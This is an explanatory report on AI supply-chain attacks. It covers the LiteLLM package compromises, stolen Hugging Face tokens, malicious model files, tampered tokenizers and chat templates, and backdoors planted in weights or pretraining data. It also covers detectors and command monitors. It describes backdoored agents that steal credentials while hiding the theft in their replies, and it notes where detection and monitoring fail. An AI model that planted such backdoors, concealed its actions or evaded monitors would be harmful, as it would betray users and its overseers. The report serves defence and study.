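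### October: a key that nobody revoked

After the March attack, LiteLLM built a new release pipeline with more safeguards. It also replaced long-lived PyPI tokens, the kind the attackers had stolen, with PyPI's short-lived publishing credentials. The October attackers did not need a PyPI token, because they took over the accounts that control the pipeline.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) gives the company's final account. On 27 May somebody at LiteLLM committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to the company's installation of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental system in which AI coding agents write changes and submit them to GitHub. Staff noticed quickly and overwrote the commit. They also listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key, so it still worked for anyone who had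 copied it.

On 10 October, 136 days later, an attacker used the key to enter the agent platform. The platform had a GitHub token so that its agents could submit their work. The token belonged to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation and had no limits on its scope, so the attacker gained owner-level access to every repository. LiteLLM could instead have given the platform a separate account with access to a few repositories. The token also came from a login that had already passed two-factor authentication, and GitHub did not require a second factor again before sensitive changes.

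The attacker then used the build pipeline to collect more credentials. They added code to branches of internal repositories, which triggered automated workflows and sent out the secrets the workflows could access. These included the GitHub tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights. The attacker also got into several other internal systems, where they mainly looked for keys to AI providers' models.

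With three people's tokens, the attacker could propose a change from one account and approve it from another. They first tried to alter the repository that controls releases so that it would build the package from a malicious repository. Strict approval rules blocked the change, so they used the owner's token to switch the rules off and then made it, which left more obvious traces in the logs.

A release normally needed a further approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, the company had temporarily relaxed this requirement to publish fixes more often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start a release and another to approve it. Wang notes that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the device requirement, so the relaxed rule made the attack harder to notice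 but was probably not essential.

LiteLLM first gave a different explanation. Markovic reported the day after the attack that the company suspected a recently patched vulnerability and believed the attacker had found the tokens in logs. Wang's later account replaces those theories. Markovic also reported the company's finding that the attacker had used one of the three accounts to delete workflow records, which left investigators with fewer logs. Wang's account is still credible on the main points, partly because it is unflattering to the company that published it.

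### October: LiteLLM 1.107.0

The malicious version 1.107.0 appeared on PyPI at 11:39 UTC on 21 October, and poisoned container images followed seven minutes later on Docker Hub and GitHub's container registry. The images carried the tags "v1.107.0", "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable", so they could reach systems whose operators had never chosen the new version. The release also carried a valid signature because LiteLLM's official pipeline had built it.

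*Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) compared the package with LiteLLM's public source code. The package largely matched a genuine recent version, but the malicious files did not appear in any public commit, so someone who reviewed the project's code on GitHub before upgrading would have found nothing suspicious.

The new malware resembled the March version but did more. It ran whenever Python started and took cloud credentials, pipeline secrets, browser passwords and tokens for AI tools. It also copied the AI providers' keys from the gateway's own database. A second component contacted the attacker's server every hour, repeated the theft and could install more code. Replacing the stolen keys while this component was still running would have given the attacker the new keys too.

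LiteLLM's staff learned of the release shortly before 13:00 UTC. The package was available on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes, until 13:23. The images stayed up for 2 hours and 34 minutes, until 14:20, because the company had to wake the people who could log in to its Docker registry. Customers who used LiteLLM's private enterprise registry were not affected.

The two attacks exposed different users because the stolen credentials had different scopes. The March token could publish only a Python package, so the official container image was not compromised. In October the attacker controlled the process that produces both the package and the images.

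### What the October attacker did with the stolen keys

*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that Wiz found users had downloaded the malicious package about 49,000 times. That is about 470 downloads a minute, compared with about 780 in March. The rate may be lower because more users pinned their versions after the first attack, but the counts come from different organisations, and LiteLLM's normal traffic may also have changed.

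About four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was trying stolen AWS credentials to see which AI models each account could use. Wiz recognised the pattern as LLMjacking, in which criminals run AI models on a victim's account and the victim gets the bill. This suits a thief who has just collected thousands of credentials, because a working cloud account is valuable immediately, even to someone who knows nothing about the victim's business. The attacker's earlier search for AI providers' keys inside LiteLLM suggests the same motive. Wiz saw the attacker checking the accounts, but Martin's report gives no figures for models run or money lost.

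By 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach through version 1.107.0, and nobody had identified the attacker. The malware started together with Python, as it had in March, but security companies had since described this method in detail and anyone could have copied it. The arrests in Perth came eight weeks before the October attack, so either other members of TeamPCP were still active or somebody else was responsible.

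### Which links of the chain the attacks prove

The earlier example of a developer's laptop was hypothetical, but criminals carried out several of its steps against real companies in the 2026 attacks.

| Link | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| From a developer's tool to a credential | The Trivy scanner exposed LiteLLM's PyPI token | The agent platform exposed the owner's GitHub token |
| From a credential to a poisoned package | LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | LiteLLM 1.107.0 |
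| From a credential to a poisoned container image | Trivy images on Docker Hub | LiteLLM images under four tags |
| From a credential to altered weights or training | No reported case | No reported case |

The evidence for the link to poisoned container images is particularly good. Docker confirmed the poisoned Trivy images from its own registry, and LiteLLM confirmed that the attacker had published poisoned images through its pipeline. The evidence connecting Trivy to LiteLLM's PyPI token is a statement from PyPI and a more cautious one from LiteLLM, and no published account contradicts them.

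No one is known to have changed a model in either attack. LiteLLM passes requests to models that other companies run, so attackers looking for weights were more likely to find them through its users than in its own repositories. The stolen cloud credentials may well have given access to some companies' training data and checkpoints. Investigators reported account testing, searches for AI access and extortion, all of which can bring in money within days. Poisoning a model takes more work, and a poisoned model has no obvious buyer, which may be why thieves of this kind left models alone. But most of the exposed organisations have not described what happened inside their systems, and a company that replaces its stolen keys does not necessarily check its weights. The malware collected environment variables in both March and October, and these may have included Hugging Face write tokens.

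## How does a stolen credential lead to a poisoned model in a repository?

A thief who finds a Hugging Face token with write scope can reach the machines that run its owner's models in four steps:

1. The thief asks the Hub what the token permits. The reply lists the owner's name, the organisations they belong to and their permissions in each.
2. The thief uploads changed files to one of the models the token covers. The Hub records them as a new commit, which is a saved set of changes to the repository.
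3. Elsewhere, a server, a training job or a developer's program requests the model by name and receives the newest version.
4. The program loads the changed files.

Users are unlikely to notice the change unless they look at the repository's list of commits.

The third step works because many programs name only the model. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, recommend that developers also name a specific commit with the `revision` setting. A commit's identifier is a hash calculated from the repository's contents and history, so a thief's malicious commit gets a new identifier, and programs that request the old one never fetch it. Naming a branch such as "main" does not help, because the branch moves to each new commit.

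Like an image digest, a fixed revision protects users only if the files were clean when somebody recorded it. Developers also have to change the revision when they want an improved model. If they copy the newest identifier without checking what changed, they may bring in the malicious commit.

### Tokens that developers leaked

In November 2023 the security company Lasso searched public code on GitHub and the Hugging Face Hub for strings that looked like Hugging Face tokens, then tested which ones still worked on the Hub. Lanyado (2023), in *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*, reports 1,681 valid tokens, which gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Google. Of these tokens, 655 (roughly 39%) had write permission, and 77 of those (about 5% of all valid tokens) could change what an organisation published in its repositories. TechTarget's *Exposed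 Hugging Face API tokens jeopardized GenAI models* describes the 655 as organisations, but Lasso counted users' tokens.

Lasso's researchers had write access to the organisations behind three families of open models: Meta's Llama 2, EleutherAI's Pythia and BigScience's Bloom. They demonstrated it by creating a repository called "test" in Meta's organisation, without altering any existing model. They could also write to 14 datasets, some with hundreds of thousands of downloads a month, and could have copied more than 10,000 private models. Lasso told the owners, and many of them, including Meta, Google and Microsoft, revoked their tokens the same day. Hugging Face told TechTarget that it had invalidated all the tokens Lasso found.

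Developers have continued to leak tokens. Tenable (2025), a security company, reported a privileged token in the public code of LLaVA-NeXT, an open-source AI project. The maintainers did not reply to the company's messages, so Tenable advised people to treat every model from three affected organisations as untrusted.

Hugging Face's Python client also made tokens easier to steal. Aikido's *huggingface-hub is vulnerable to Information Disclosure* (2026) found that versions 0.10.0 to 1.15.0 often saved tokens in files that every user of the computer could read. Version 1.16.0 fixed this. The flaw mattered most on shared machines, since malware running under the developer's own account could read the files even with the fix.

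### What Hugging Face has changed

In 2024 an intruder may have obtained secrets from Spaces, the Hugging Face service where users run small applications. The company then removed organisation-wide tokens and made fine-grained tokens the default, according to SecurityWeek.

Hugging Face has also let build pipelines publish without a stored token since 8 June 2026, according to its *Changelog*. Four days later the company introduced service accounts, which belong to an organisation instead of a person and accept only fine-grained tokens. An automated job can now have its own account with access to only the repositories it needs, so it no longer has to use an employee's token.

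Anyone who finds a leaked token can also revoke it. The token stops working immediately, and Hugging Face emails the owner. If this option had existed in 2023, Lasso could have revoked all 1,681 tokens itself.

Organisations on Hugging Face's paid plans can refuse broad read and write tokens, or require an administrator to approve each fine-grained one, but the default policy accepts broad tokens (*Tokens Management*). A stolen write token of the kind Lasso found would therefore work against an organisation that has kept the default.

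### A bot that could propose changes to any model

Hugging Face once ran a service that converted models from the pickle format to the safer safetensors format. A user named a repository, and the service loaded its pickle file, wrote a safetensors copy and offered the copy to the owner in a pull request from an official account called SFconvertbot. Anyone could request a conversion of any public model, including other people's.

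HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* showed in February 2024 that an attacker could take over the Safetensors conversion service. The service loaded pickle files from strangers, and loading a pickle file can run code. The researchers submitted a model containing their own code, and the service ran it. That code could have read the token of the service's bot from an environment variable and sent it to an outside address. An attacker with the token could have proposed changes to every repository on the Hub in the bot's name.

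HiddenLayer stopped before taking the token, but said somebody else might already have compromised the service. The service used conversion code from the safetensors project, and Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) had listed the project's PyTorch conversion utility as vulnerable to arbitrary code execution.

A credential without write access can still be dangerous if people routinely approve whatever its holder proposes. The bot could only propose changes, which an owner had to accept. Owners often did, because the proposals came from Hugging Face and promised better security. The bot had made 42,657 contributions by then. The owner of one Google image model, which had 3.8 million downloads in the previous month, had accepted the bot's pull request and rejected another that edited the model's description. HiddenLayer found no sign of tampering in that model.

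### What an attacker can change in the repository

Once an attacker can add a commit, the effect depends on which files they change. Safetensors removes one of the possibilities.

| What the attacker changes | What it can do | Does safetensors prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weight file in pickle format | Run code while a program reads the file | Yes, if the program reads only the safetensors file |
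| Loading script | Run code if the user allows code from the repository | No |
| Configuration | Change how the model runs, or run code through a flaw in the loading software | No |
| Tokenizer | Change the text that the model receives or the user sees | No |
| Chat template | Add instructions to every conversation | No |
| Values of the weights | Change the model's behaviour | No |

Pickle files can run code because they contain instructions for rebuilding Python objects, and those instructions can call other functions. Safetensors files contain no instructions, but they can still hold the weights of a model with a backdoor.

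A safetensors file also leaves out the model's architecture, which must be defined elsewhere. If the definition comes from a library the user already trusts, loading the model carries little remaining risk. If it comes from a script in the same repository, an attacker who can no longer put code in the weight file can put it in the script.

### Formats that promise to load whole models safely

The developers of some tools promise safe loading even though the tools store a model's design and weights together. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) tested that promise in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*. They compared five ML frameworks and five model-sharing sites, then studied the code of two such tools, Keras and Skops. Keras, a framework for neural networks, has a "safe mode" meant to block embedded code. Skops saves models from scikit-learn, a library for simpler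 kinds of machine learning. Both describe a model's structure in JSON, a plain-text data format.

The researchers found six previously unknown flaws, three in each tool, all of which let a malicious model run code on the computer that loaded it. JSON cannot run by itself, but the loading software reads names from the file and looks up the matching functions. In the first Keras flaw, a file could name a function unrelated to neural networks, and Keras would call it. Keras's developers then allowed only a short list of trusted modules, but the researchers got past the list using Keras's own functions, one of which could switch safe mode off. They also found that Keras silently ignored the safe-mode setting for files in an older format.

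The developers of both tools have released fixes for all six flaws. Keras versions from 2023 still had far more downloads than most of the newer ones, so many users don't have the fixes. Google's security team told the researchers not to rely on safe mode as a security boundary, and wrote that "loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code".

Transformers has had similar vulnerabilities, including the configuration flaw that Pluto Security disclosed in June 2026. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers SEW convert_config Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes another, which let a malicious checkpoint run code when a user converted it.

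Even so, the word "safe" strongly reassures users. Digregorio and colleagues showed short loading scripts to 53 people who had loaded or shared models. With Keras's safe mode off, participants rated their comfort at 4.5 out of 10 on average, and 44 worried about code execution. With it on, the average rose to 7.8 and only 8 worried. The sample is too small to represent all practitioners, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

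### How well scanners catch malicious files

The Hub scans uploaded models with several tools and shows the most serious result as a label. With Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded a working exploit for each of their six flaws, several weeks after the flaws became public. The Hub labelled three of the exploits "Unsafe". A fourth got no final label because one scanner did not finish. The Hub labelled the other two, both in the Skops format, "Safe" because no scanner could check that format. The scanners also raised false alarms. For example, they marked harmless Keras models "Unsafe" because the models contained a layer type that can hold code.

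These errors make the best-known scanning figures hard to interpret. By April 2025 the security company Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions on the Hub and reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. The Next Web's *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) repeats these numbers and adds that another company, JFrog, found just over 100 models that could run arbitrary code. A "suspicious issue" may be an ordinary feature that an attacker could misuse, so Protect AI's figures are not counts of malicious models.

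An attacker can change several of the files stored with the weights without adding malicious code, and a scanner that looks for such code is unlikely to notice.

### Tokenizers and chat templates

A tokenizer's vocabulary pairs each number the model uses with a piece of text. If an attacker replaces the text for one number, the model still outputs the same number, but the user or a connected program receives different words. HiddenLayer showed in 2026 that changing a single entry is enough to affect every later use of the model. The attack works on models in safetensors, in ONNX, which permits only a limited set of operations, and in GGUF, which stores the weights, tokenizer and settings in one file.

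NVIDIA points out that tokenizer files are easy to edit because they are plain text, and that programs often load them without the user noticing. The tokenizer normally stays the same even when developers retrain a model, so a commit that changes it without explanation is worth investigating.

A chat template arranges the user's messages and any standing instructions in the layout the model learned during training. An attacker who edits the template can insert an instruction that the model receives in every conversation without the user seeing it. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* describes such a template as a "quiet, persistent policy layer". Its survey of GGUF templates on the Hub covered about 219,000 model files in January 2026, too many to read by hand.

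### Conjunctive poisoning

Many applications surround the model with code called a wrapper, which builds the prompt and formats the answer. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) tested what an attacker can do by changing only the wrapper and its settings file. The hypothetical attacker is a malicious developer who takes a genuine model, leaves the weights alone and re-uploads it with a modified wrapper. If the original repository contains a wrapper, a thief with a write token could modify it there.

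The modified wrapper runs two checks each time the model answers. It uses a secret key to verify a hidden marker in its own text, and it compares a hash of its code with a value in the settings file. The attack is called "conjunctive" because the wrapper alters the answer only if both checks succeed. A reviewer who inspects only the wrapper or only the settings file sees just part of the mechanism.

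The researchers tried this with fifteen language and vision-language models, and used a harmless visible banner as the alteration. They published detailed results against defences for five of the models:

| Defence | Share of cases in which the alteration still worked |
|---|---|
| None | 91–100% |
| Inspecting the settings file | 73–80% |
| Scanning the wrapper | 71–78% |
| PromptShield, which flags suspicious text | 68–76% |
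| Signing the weights but not the wrapper or settings | 75–82% |

The models stayed almost as accurate as before, with scores on six of seven standard tests changing by less than two percentage points. The seventh test measured the wording of image captions, so the inserted text lowered the score, and removing that text restored it. An ordinary accuracy test would probably miss the attack.

The number of models makes the result look more general than it is, because the wrapper edits the text after the model has finished, so it hardly matters which model wrote it. The two checks gave the expected result every time, as ordinary program code should. The paper attributes the failures to formatting, the way the tests read the answers, and filtering by the defences. The table therefore doesn't reliably show how well each defence would protect against a different alteration. When the researchers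 tried to reorder recommendations instead of adding a banner, they succeeded in only 17% of cases, mainly because few answers contained a list.

The secret key also limits the attack, because it is not in the published files and the machine running the wrapper has to receive it separately, for example through an environment variable. An attacker who can only edit the repository would need some way to put the key on that machine, or would have to use a simpler change that a reviewer could spot more easily.

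The experiment shows that checking the weights alone is not enough. Arif and colleagues note that the attack fails if the publisher's signature also covers the wrapper and settings, because any change to those files makes the signature invalid.

### Abandoned names

An attacker can also get a malicious model into other people's systems without stealing anything. When a user or organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, the account name becomes available again. An attacker can register it, upload a malicious model under the old model's name and wait for programs that still request that name.

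Users sometimes get a warning, because requests for the model fail after the deletion until the attacker replaces it. There may be no warning if the owner first moved the model to another account. The Hub then redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so they keep working after the owner deletes the old account. Once an attacker registers the old name, their model takes priority over the redirect. A company can easily leave an old name available in this way when it renames itself or buys another company.

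Saraf and Balassiano, of Palo Alto Networks' security research group Unit 42, tested the attack on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both platforms offered models whose original authors no longer had accounts. For each platform, the researchers registered one of these abandoned account names and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to them. When they deployed the models, they gained access to the machines running the code. On Google's platform, this was a container with limited permissions. On Azure, they gained the same permissions as the customer's model service, which an attacker could have used as a starting point for further access. The researchers removed the code after each test.

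They also found thousands of vulnerable projects on GitHub, including some popular ones. Google now scans its catalogue every day for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks their deployment. This protects Google's customers but not the GitHub projects. Pinning a model to a specific commit protects both, because the attacker's repository will not contain that commit with different files.

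### The fake OpenAI repository

Impersonation is simpler still, because the attacker needs only a convincing name. In May 2026 somebody published a repository called "Open-OSS/privacy-filter" that imitated OpenAI's real Privacy Filter model. They copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, but added instructions to run a script from the repository. On Windows, the script installed a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. Safetensors would not have prevented the theft, because users ran the script themselves.

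The repository reached first place on the Hub's trending list. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) recorded about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, and judged both figures "almost certainly artificially inflated". The evidence is stronger for the likes, because 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names that looked automatically generated and followed one of two patterns. HiddenLayer does not estimate how many downloads were real or how many computers were infected, so the download figure is not a count of victims.

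HiddenLayer also found nearly identical malicious code in six repositories under another account, all uploaded on 24 April. The stolen data included SSH keys, so one attack of this kind can supply the credentials for the next.

### Whether anyone has altered an established model this way

There is no known confirmed case of an attacker using a stolen token to alter an established model. Lasso's researchers came close in 2023, but they only created an empty repository. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an intruder took several of the company's service credentials in July 2026, but that the company found no evidence of tampering with public models.

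The lack of reported cases is some evidence that famous public models haven't been crudely attacked, because somebody would probably have noticed. Anyone can see their commits, many users have older copies to compare, and a new loading script or an edited template can be read as text. Altered weights are harder to recognise, because comparing them requires a program and a malicious change can look like a routine update. Only the company itself could notice an attack on its private repository, and it might not tell anyone.

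Attackers may also have had little reason to use stolen credentials to poison models. A thief with a write token for a well-known model can reach many users, but the owner may revoke the token or spot the commit at any time. Whoever made the fake OpenAI repository reached the top of the trending list with a new account and a copied description.

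## If a model's weights are altered, can anyone tell?

A trusted digest of the original file can show that somebody has changed a model's weights, but not what the change does. Nobody can work that out by reading the weights like a script, because each weight affects the calculation for many different inputs and its effect depends on the other weights.

Scanners that look for malicious code also miss harmful behaviour in the weights. Haryati and Zychlinski (2026), in *Model-as-a-Trojan*, trained such a model. It behaved like an ordinary chatbot until they let it run commands as an agent. Then, in a laboratory test, it sent a fake secret to an outside server and answered the user's question normally.

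An attacker can alter the finished model, which requires only write access to its files, or poison its training, which requires access to the data or the training run.

### Altering a finished model

In 2023 Huynh and Hardouin of the company Mithril Security edited GPT-J-6B, a finished open language model, to give false information on one subject, as they describe in *PoisonGPT*. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the altered model named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. Mithril uploaded it from its own account, without a stolen token, under the name "EleuterAI", one letter short of the real developer, EleutherAI.

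Standard benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, did not reveal the edit. Users had to ask about the Moon landing to get the false answer, but they did not need to know a secret trigger. The page warned visitors that it was not the real EleutherAI, and Huynh later called the model "mostly an educational example with little impact".

Tanveer (2026) shows in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* that changing about 0.0002% of Phi-2's 2.78 billion weights (roughly 5,600 numbers) was enough to make a trigger produce a short fixed marker. The edit took 332 seconds. On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model's first choice for the next piece of text always matched the original's. Eight prompts are too few to show that the model was otherwise unchanged, and a similar edit to the much smaller GPT-2 badly disrupted its ordinary output.

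Attackers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, did this with an adapter, a small file of weight changes that users add to a base model. Lelle trained the adapter to recognise malicious prompts, but added 25 poisoned examples to the 546 normal ones. The adapter then let through every malicious prompt that contained the trigger. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts was 95.7%, the same as without the poisoned examples. With a larger base model, 15 poisoned examples were enough.

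A more complicated behaviour took more poisoned examples. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, fine-tuned agents with 4 and 8 billion weights to steal the user's credentials once the system date reached 2026. The agents did so on at least 99.6% of requests with that date, while also doing the work the user asked for. In the main test, their replies never mentioned the theft. In 161 training runs on the smaller model, it never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, but commonly learned it from about 1,000 or more. The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, so adding clean data did not prevent the attack.

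The 8-billion-weight agents scored within 0.6 percentage points of the original model on average across 18 benchmarks. The smaller agents lost about six points, but Pallakonda and colleagues found that poisoned models scored much like models that had been fine-tuned harmlessly, so a buyer who noticed the drop would have no particular reason to suspect a backdoor.

### Poisoning the training data

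A model trained on poisoned data has a genuine digest and signature, and there may be no clean version to compare it with.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns from an enormous collection of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, to find out how many poisoned documents an attacker would need to plant a backdoor. The backdoor made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

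The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but did not work with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the poison made up only 0.00016% of their training data. When the researchers fine-tuned existing models, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also made little difference.

Producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour, though. Before releasing a model, developers also put it through post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive post-training. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

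There was already some evidence that backdoors could survive safety training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues gave models harmful behaviours that depended on a trigger, such as the year stated in the prompt. The backdoors persisted through several kinds of safety training, including training on examples chosen to provoke bad behaviour. But the researchers had inserted them after pretraining, so the study did not show whether backdoors learned from poisoned web data during pretraining would also persist.

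In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch with poison in 0.1% of the pretraining text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands. The backdoor made an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. The researchers ran each test prompt 32 times and counted a success if at least one run produced the malicious command.

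| Model size (weights) | Success when the trigger was an ordinary file path containing a company's name | Success when the trigger was a rare string of symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

A single attempt would succeed less often. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. The poisoned models almost never produced the command without the trigger.

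This attack needed far more than 250 poisoned documents. In this experiment, a poisoning rate of 0.1% was about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the largest model produced the command on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. The 250-document result is good evidence that larger datasets do not dilute a simple backdoor, but it does not mean that 250 web pages can take over a finished agent.

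Researchers also disagree about whether larger models are more vulnerable. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, attacks were more successful on larger models, but *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found that larger models kept less of the poison's effect after post-training. A model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept under 15%. That poison was meant to make the model generally prefer one name over another, without a trigger. Post-training may correct a general bias more easily than a response to a trigger that never appears in post-training, but neither study tested this explanation, and both used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

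### Searching for an unknown trigger

Benchmarks miss backdoors because they measure average behaviour on ordinary questions. Pallakonda and colleagues could not reliably tell poisoned models from harmless ones using four benchmarks for safety and truthfulness. A useful detector has to find the unusual behaviour without knowing what triggers it.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs only the suspect model. Poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, so the scanner first gets the model to repeat parts of its training data. It then tests fragments of that text as possible triggers. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output unusually predictable. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner does not have to find the exact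 phrase.

Lelle's behavioural detector adds various phrases to ordinary prompts and looks for unusual changes in the answers. It separated every poisoned adapter from the clean ones when some of the phrases resembled the trigger, but missed some poisoned adapters when none of the phrases did.

Other detectors examine the weights without running the model, and these usually need a clean reference for comparison. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, trained a classifier on adapters known to be clean or poisoned. It uses 20 measurements of each adapter, such as whether a few strong patterns dominate the weight changes.

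Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, goes further and tries to read the trigger itself:

1. Subtract the weights of the clean base model from those of the suspect.
2. For each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, measure how strongly the difference acts on it.
3. Make the same measurements for about five harmless fine-tuned versions of the base model.
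4. Pick the word that stands out most from the harmless versions.

The third step is essential because any fine-tuning of a given base model tends to affect the same words. Without it, the rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78.

The table compares these detectors with Tanveer's scanner, which combines several tests. None of them requires knowledge of the trigger. The figures for Microsoft's scanner come from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

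| Detector | Clean material the defender needs | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | None | 36 of 41 models | 0 of 13 |
| Lelle, by behaviour, with no phrase resembling the trigger | Known adapters to set the threshold | 83–87% of adapters | None |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | 400 clean adapters and 100 poisoned ones for each base model | 150 of 150 adapters | 0 of 150 |
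| Khilar | The base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions | A trigger word in 14 of 14 models | 0 of 6 |
| Tanveer | None, though a clean copy helps | 4 of 5 models | None labelled "backdoored", but all 17 clean models labelled "suspicious" |

### How far to trust the detection rates

Most of these tests are small. Zero false alarms among 13 clean models is consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as about 20%. Even a 1% rate would produce 20,000 false alarms across the 2 million models on the Hugging Face Hub. Tanveer's scanner can flag models for closer inspection, but it never cleared a clean one, so a company could not use it to approve downloads.

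The researchers also made the backdoors themselves and gave most of them a fixed, easily recognised response, which is the kind Microsoft's scanner works best on. When the backdoor made the model write insecure code, which can take many forms, the scanner found a working trigger in most but not all of six models.

Methods that examine weights have had trouble with larger models. Lelle tried one that perfectly separated poisoned adapters from clean ones on a base model with 1.5 billion weights, scoring 1.00. On a model with 7 billion weights, the score fell to 0.65, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), which covers a long American research programme, reports that weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models, while searching for the trigger took more computing power but was arguably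 the most successful approach.

The programme also found "natural" trojans, which are trigger-like weaknesses that a model develops by learning a false shortcut from its data. For example, an image model may learn to associate cows with grass. A detector can therefore find a real weakness in a model that nobody has tampered with.

An attacker who knows about a detector may be able to defeat it. Khilar designed attacks to defeat the weight-reading method, and under one of them the method failed on every model while the backdoor kept working perfectly. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assumed an attacker who does not try to evade their detector, so its perfect score may not hold against one who does.

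Detection also has a theoretical limit. Khilar cites proofs that someone who sets the weights directly can plant backdoors that no efficient examination of the weights will find. The proofs cover certain kinds of network, including some image models. A thief who replaces a model file can set its weights directly, whereas someone who poisons the data must rely on training to produce the backdoor.

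Finding a trigger does not repair the model. When Khilar restored all the weights the method examines to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem, because defenders cannot be sure that nothing remains.

### Catching the backdoor when it acts

A defender can also wait for the harmful behaviour and try to stop it, for example by monitoring the model's internal activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes simple classifiers, called probes, that detected when a sleeper-agent model was about to misbehave. They scored above 0.99 on the same scale as Lelle's scores, and some worked without any information about the trigger.

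*LLM Forensics* (2026) also reports near-perfect recognition of triggered prompts in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, but the researchers already knew the triggers. Their method is better suited to studying a known backdoor than to discovering a new one.

For agents, it may be enough to check each command before it runs. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor for this that needs neither the model's weights nor a clean copy. A small classifier examines every command and sends the most suspicious ones to a language model, which reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies them. In a test on 10,007 commands, the monitor caught every malicious one and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the harmless ones. At that rate, an agent that runs 1,000 harmless commands a day would cause about 17 false alarms.

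All the malicious commands in that test were the same credential theft in different conversations, so the result does not show how many other attacks the monitor would catch. The monitor also checks only commands, so it would miss a model that gives a false answer, as PoisonGPT did.

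## How can someone with stolen cloud access subvert a training run?

In the poisoning experiments, the researchers put the harmful examples into the training data themselves. A real attacker first needs access to that data. A stolen cloud key can provide it, because companies often store training data in the same cloud account they use for training.

### The parts of a training job

A cloud training job starts with a job definition, which lists the container image, the training code, the data, the starting checkpoint and the output location. It also contains settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. The definition includes an identity whose permissions the job will use. AWS calls this a role, and Google Cloud calls it a service account.

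The job then runs in this order:

1. The provider starts the rented machines and gives them temporary credentials for the identity.
2. The machines pull the container image and fetch the training code.
3. They read the data and the starting checkpoint, usually from a bucket, which is a named area of cloud storage.
4. They train the model and regularly save checkpoints to the output location, which is usually also in a bucket.
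5. If a machine fails, the job can restart from the latest checkpoint.

An intruder who can write to any one of these parts may be able to change the model.

| Part | What an intruder with write access could change | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Job definition | The data, code, image and settings that the run uses | An audit-log entry naming the account that made the request |
| Identity | What the job can read and write | An audit-log entry for the new permissions |
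| Data bucket | The examples the model learns from | A new file date and hash, and a log entry if the owner records file access |
| Container image | Any software in the job | A push to the registry and a new digest |
| Training code | How the job selects data and updates the weights | A commit if the code comes from a source repository, otherwise only a changed file |
| Starting checkpoint | The model's behaviour before training begins | A new file date and hash |
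| Output location | The finished weights, or a checkpoint from which the job may restart | A new hash, and sometimes a file date later than the end of the run |

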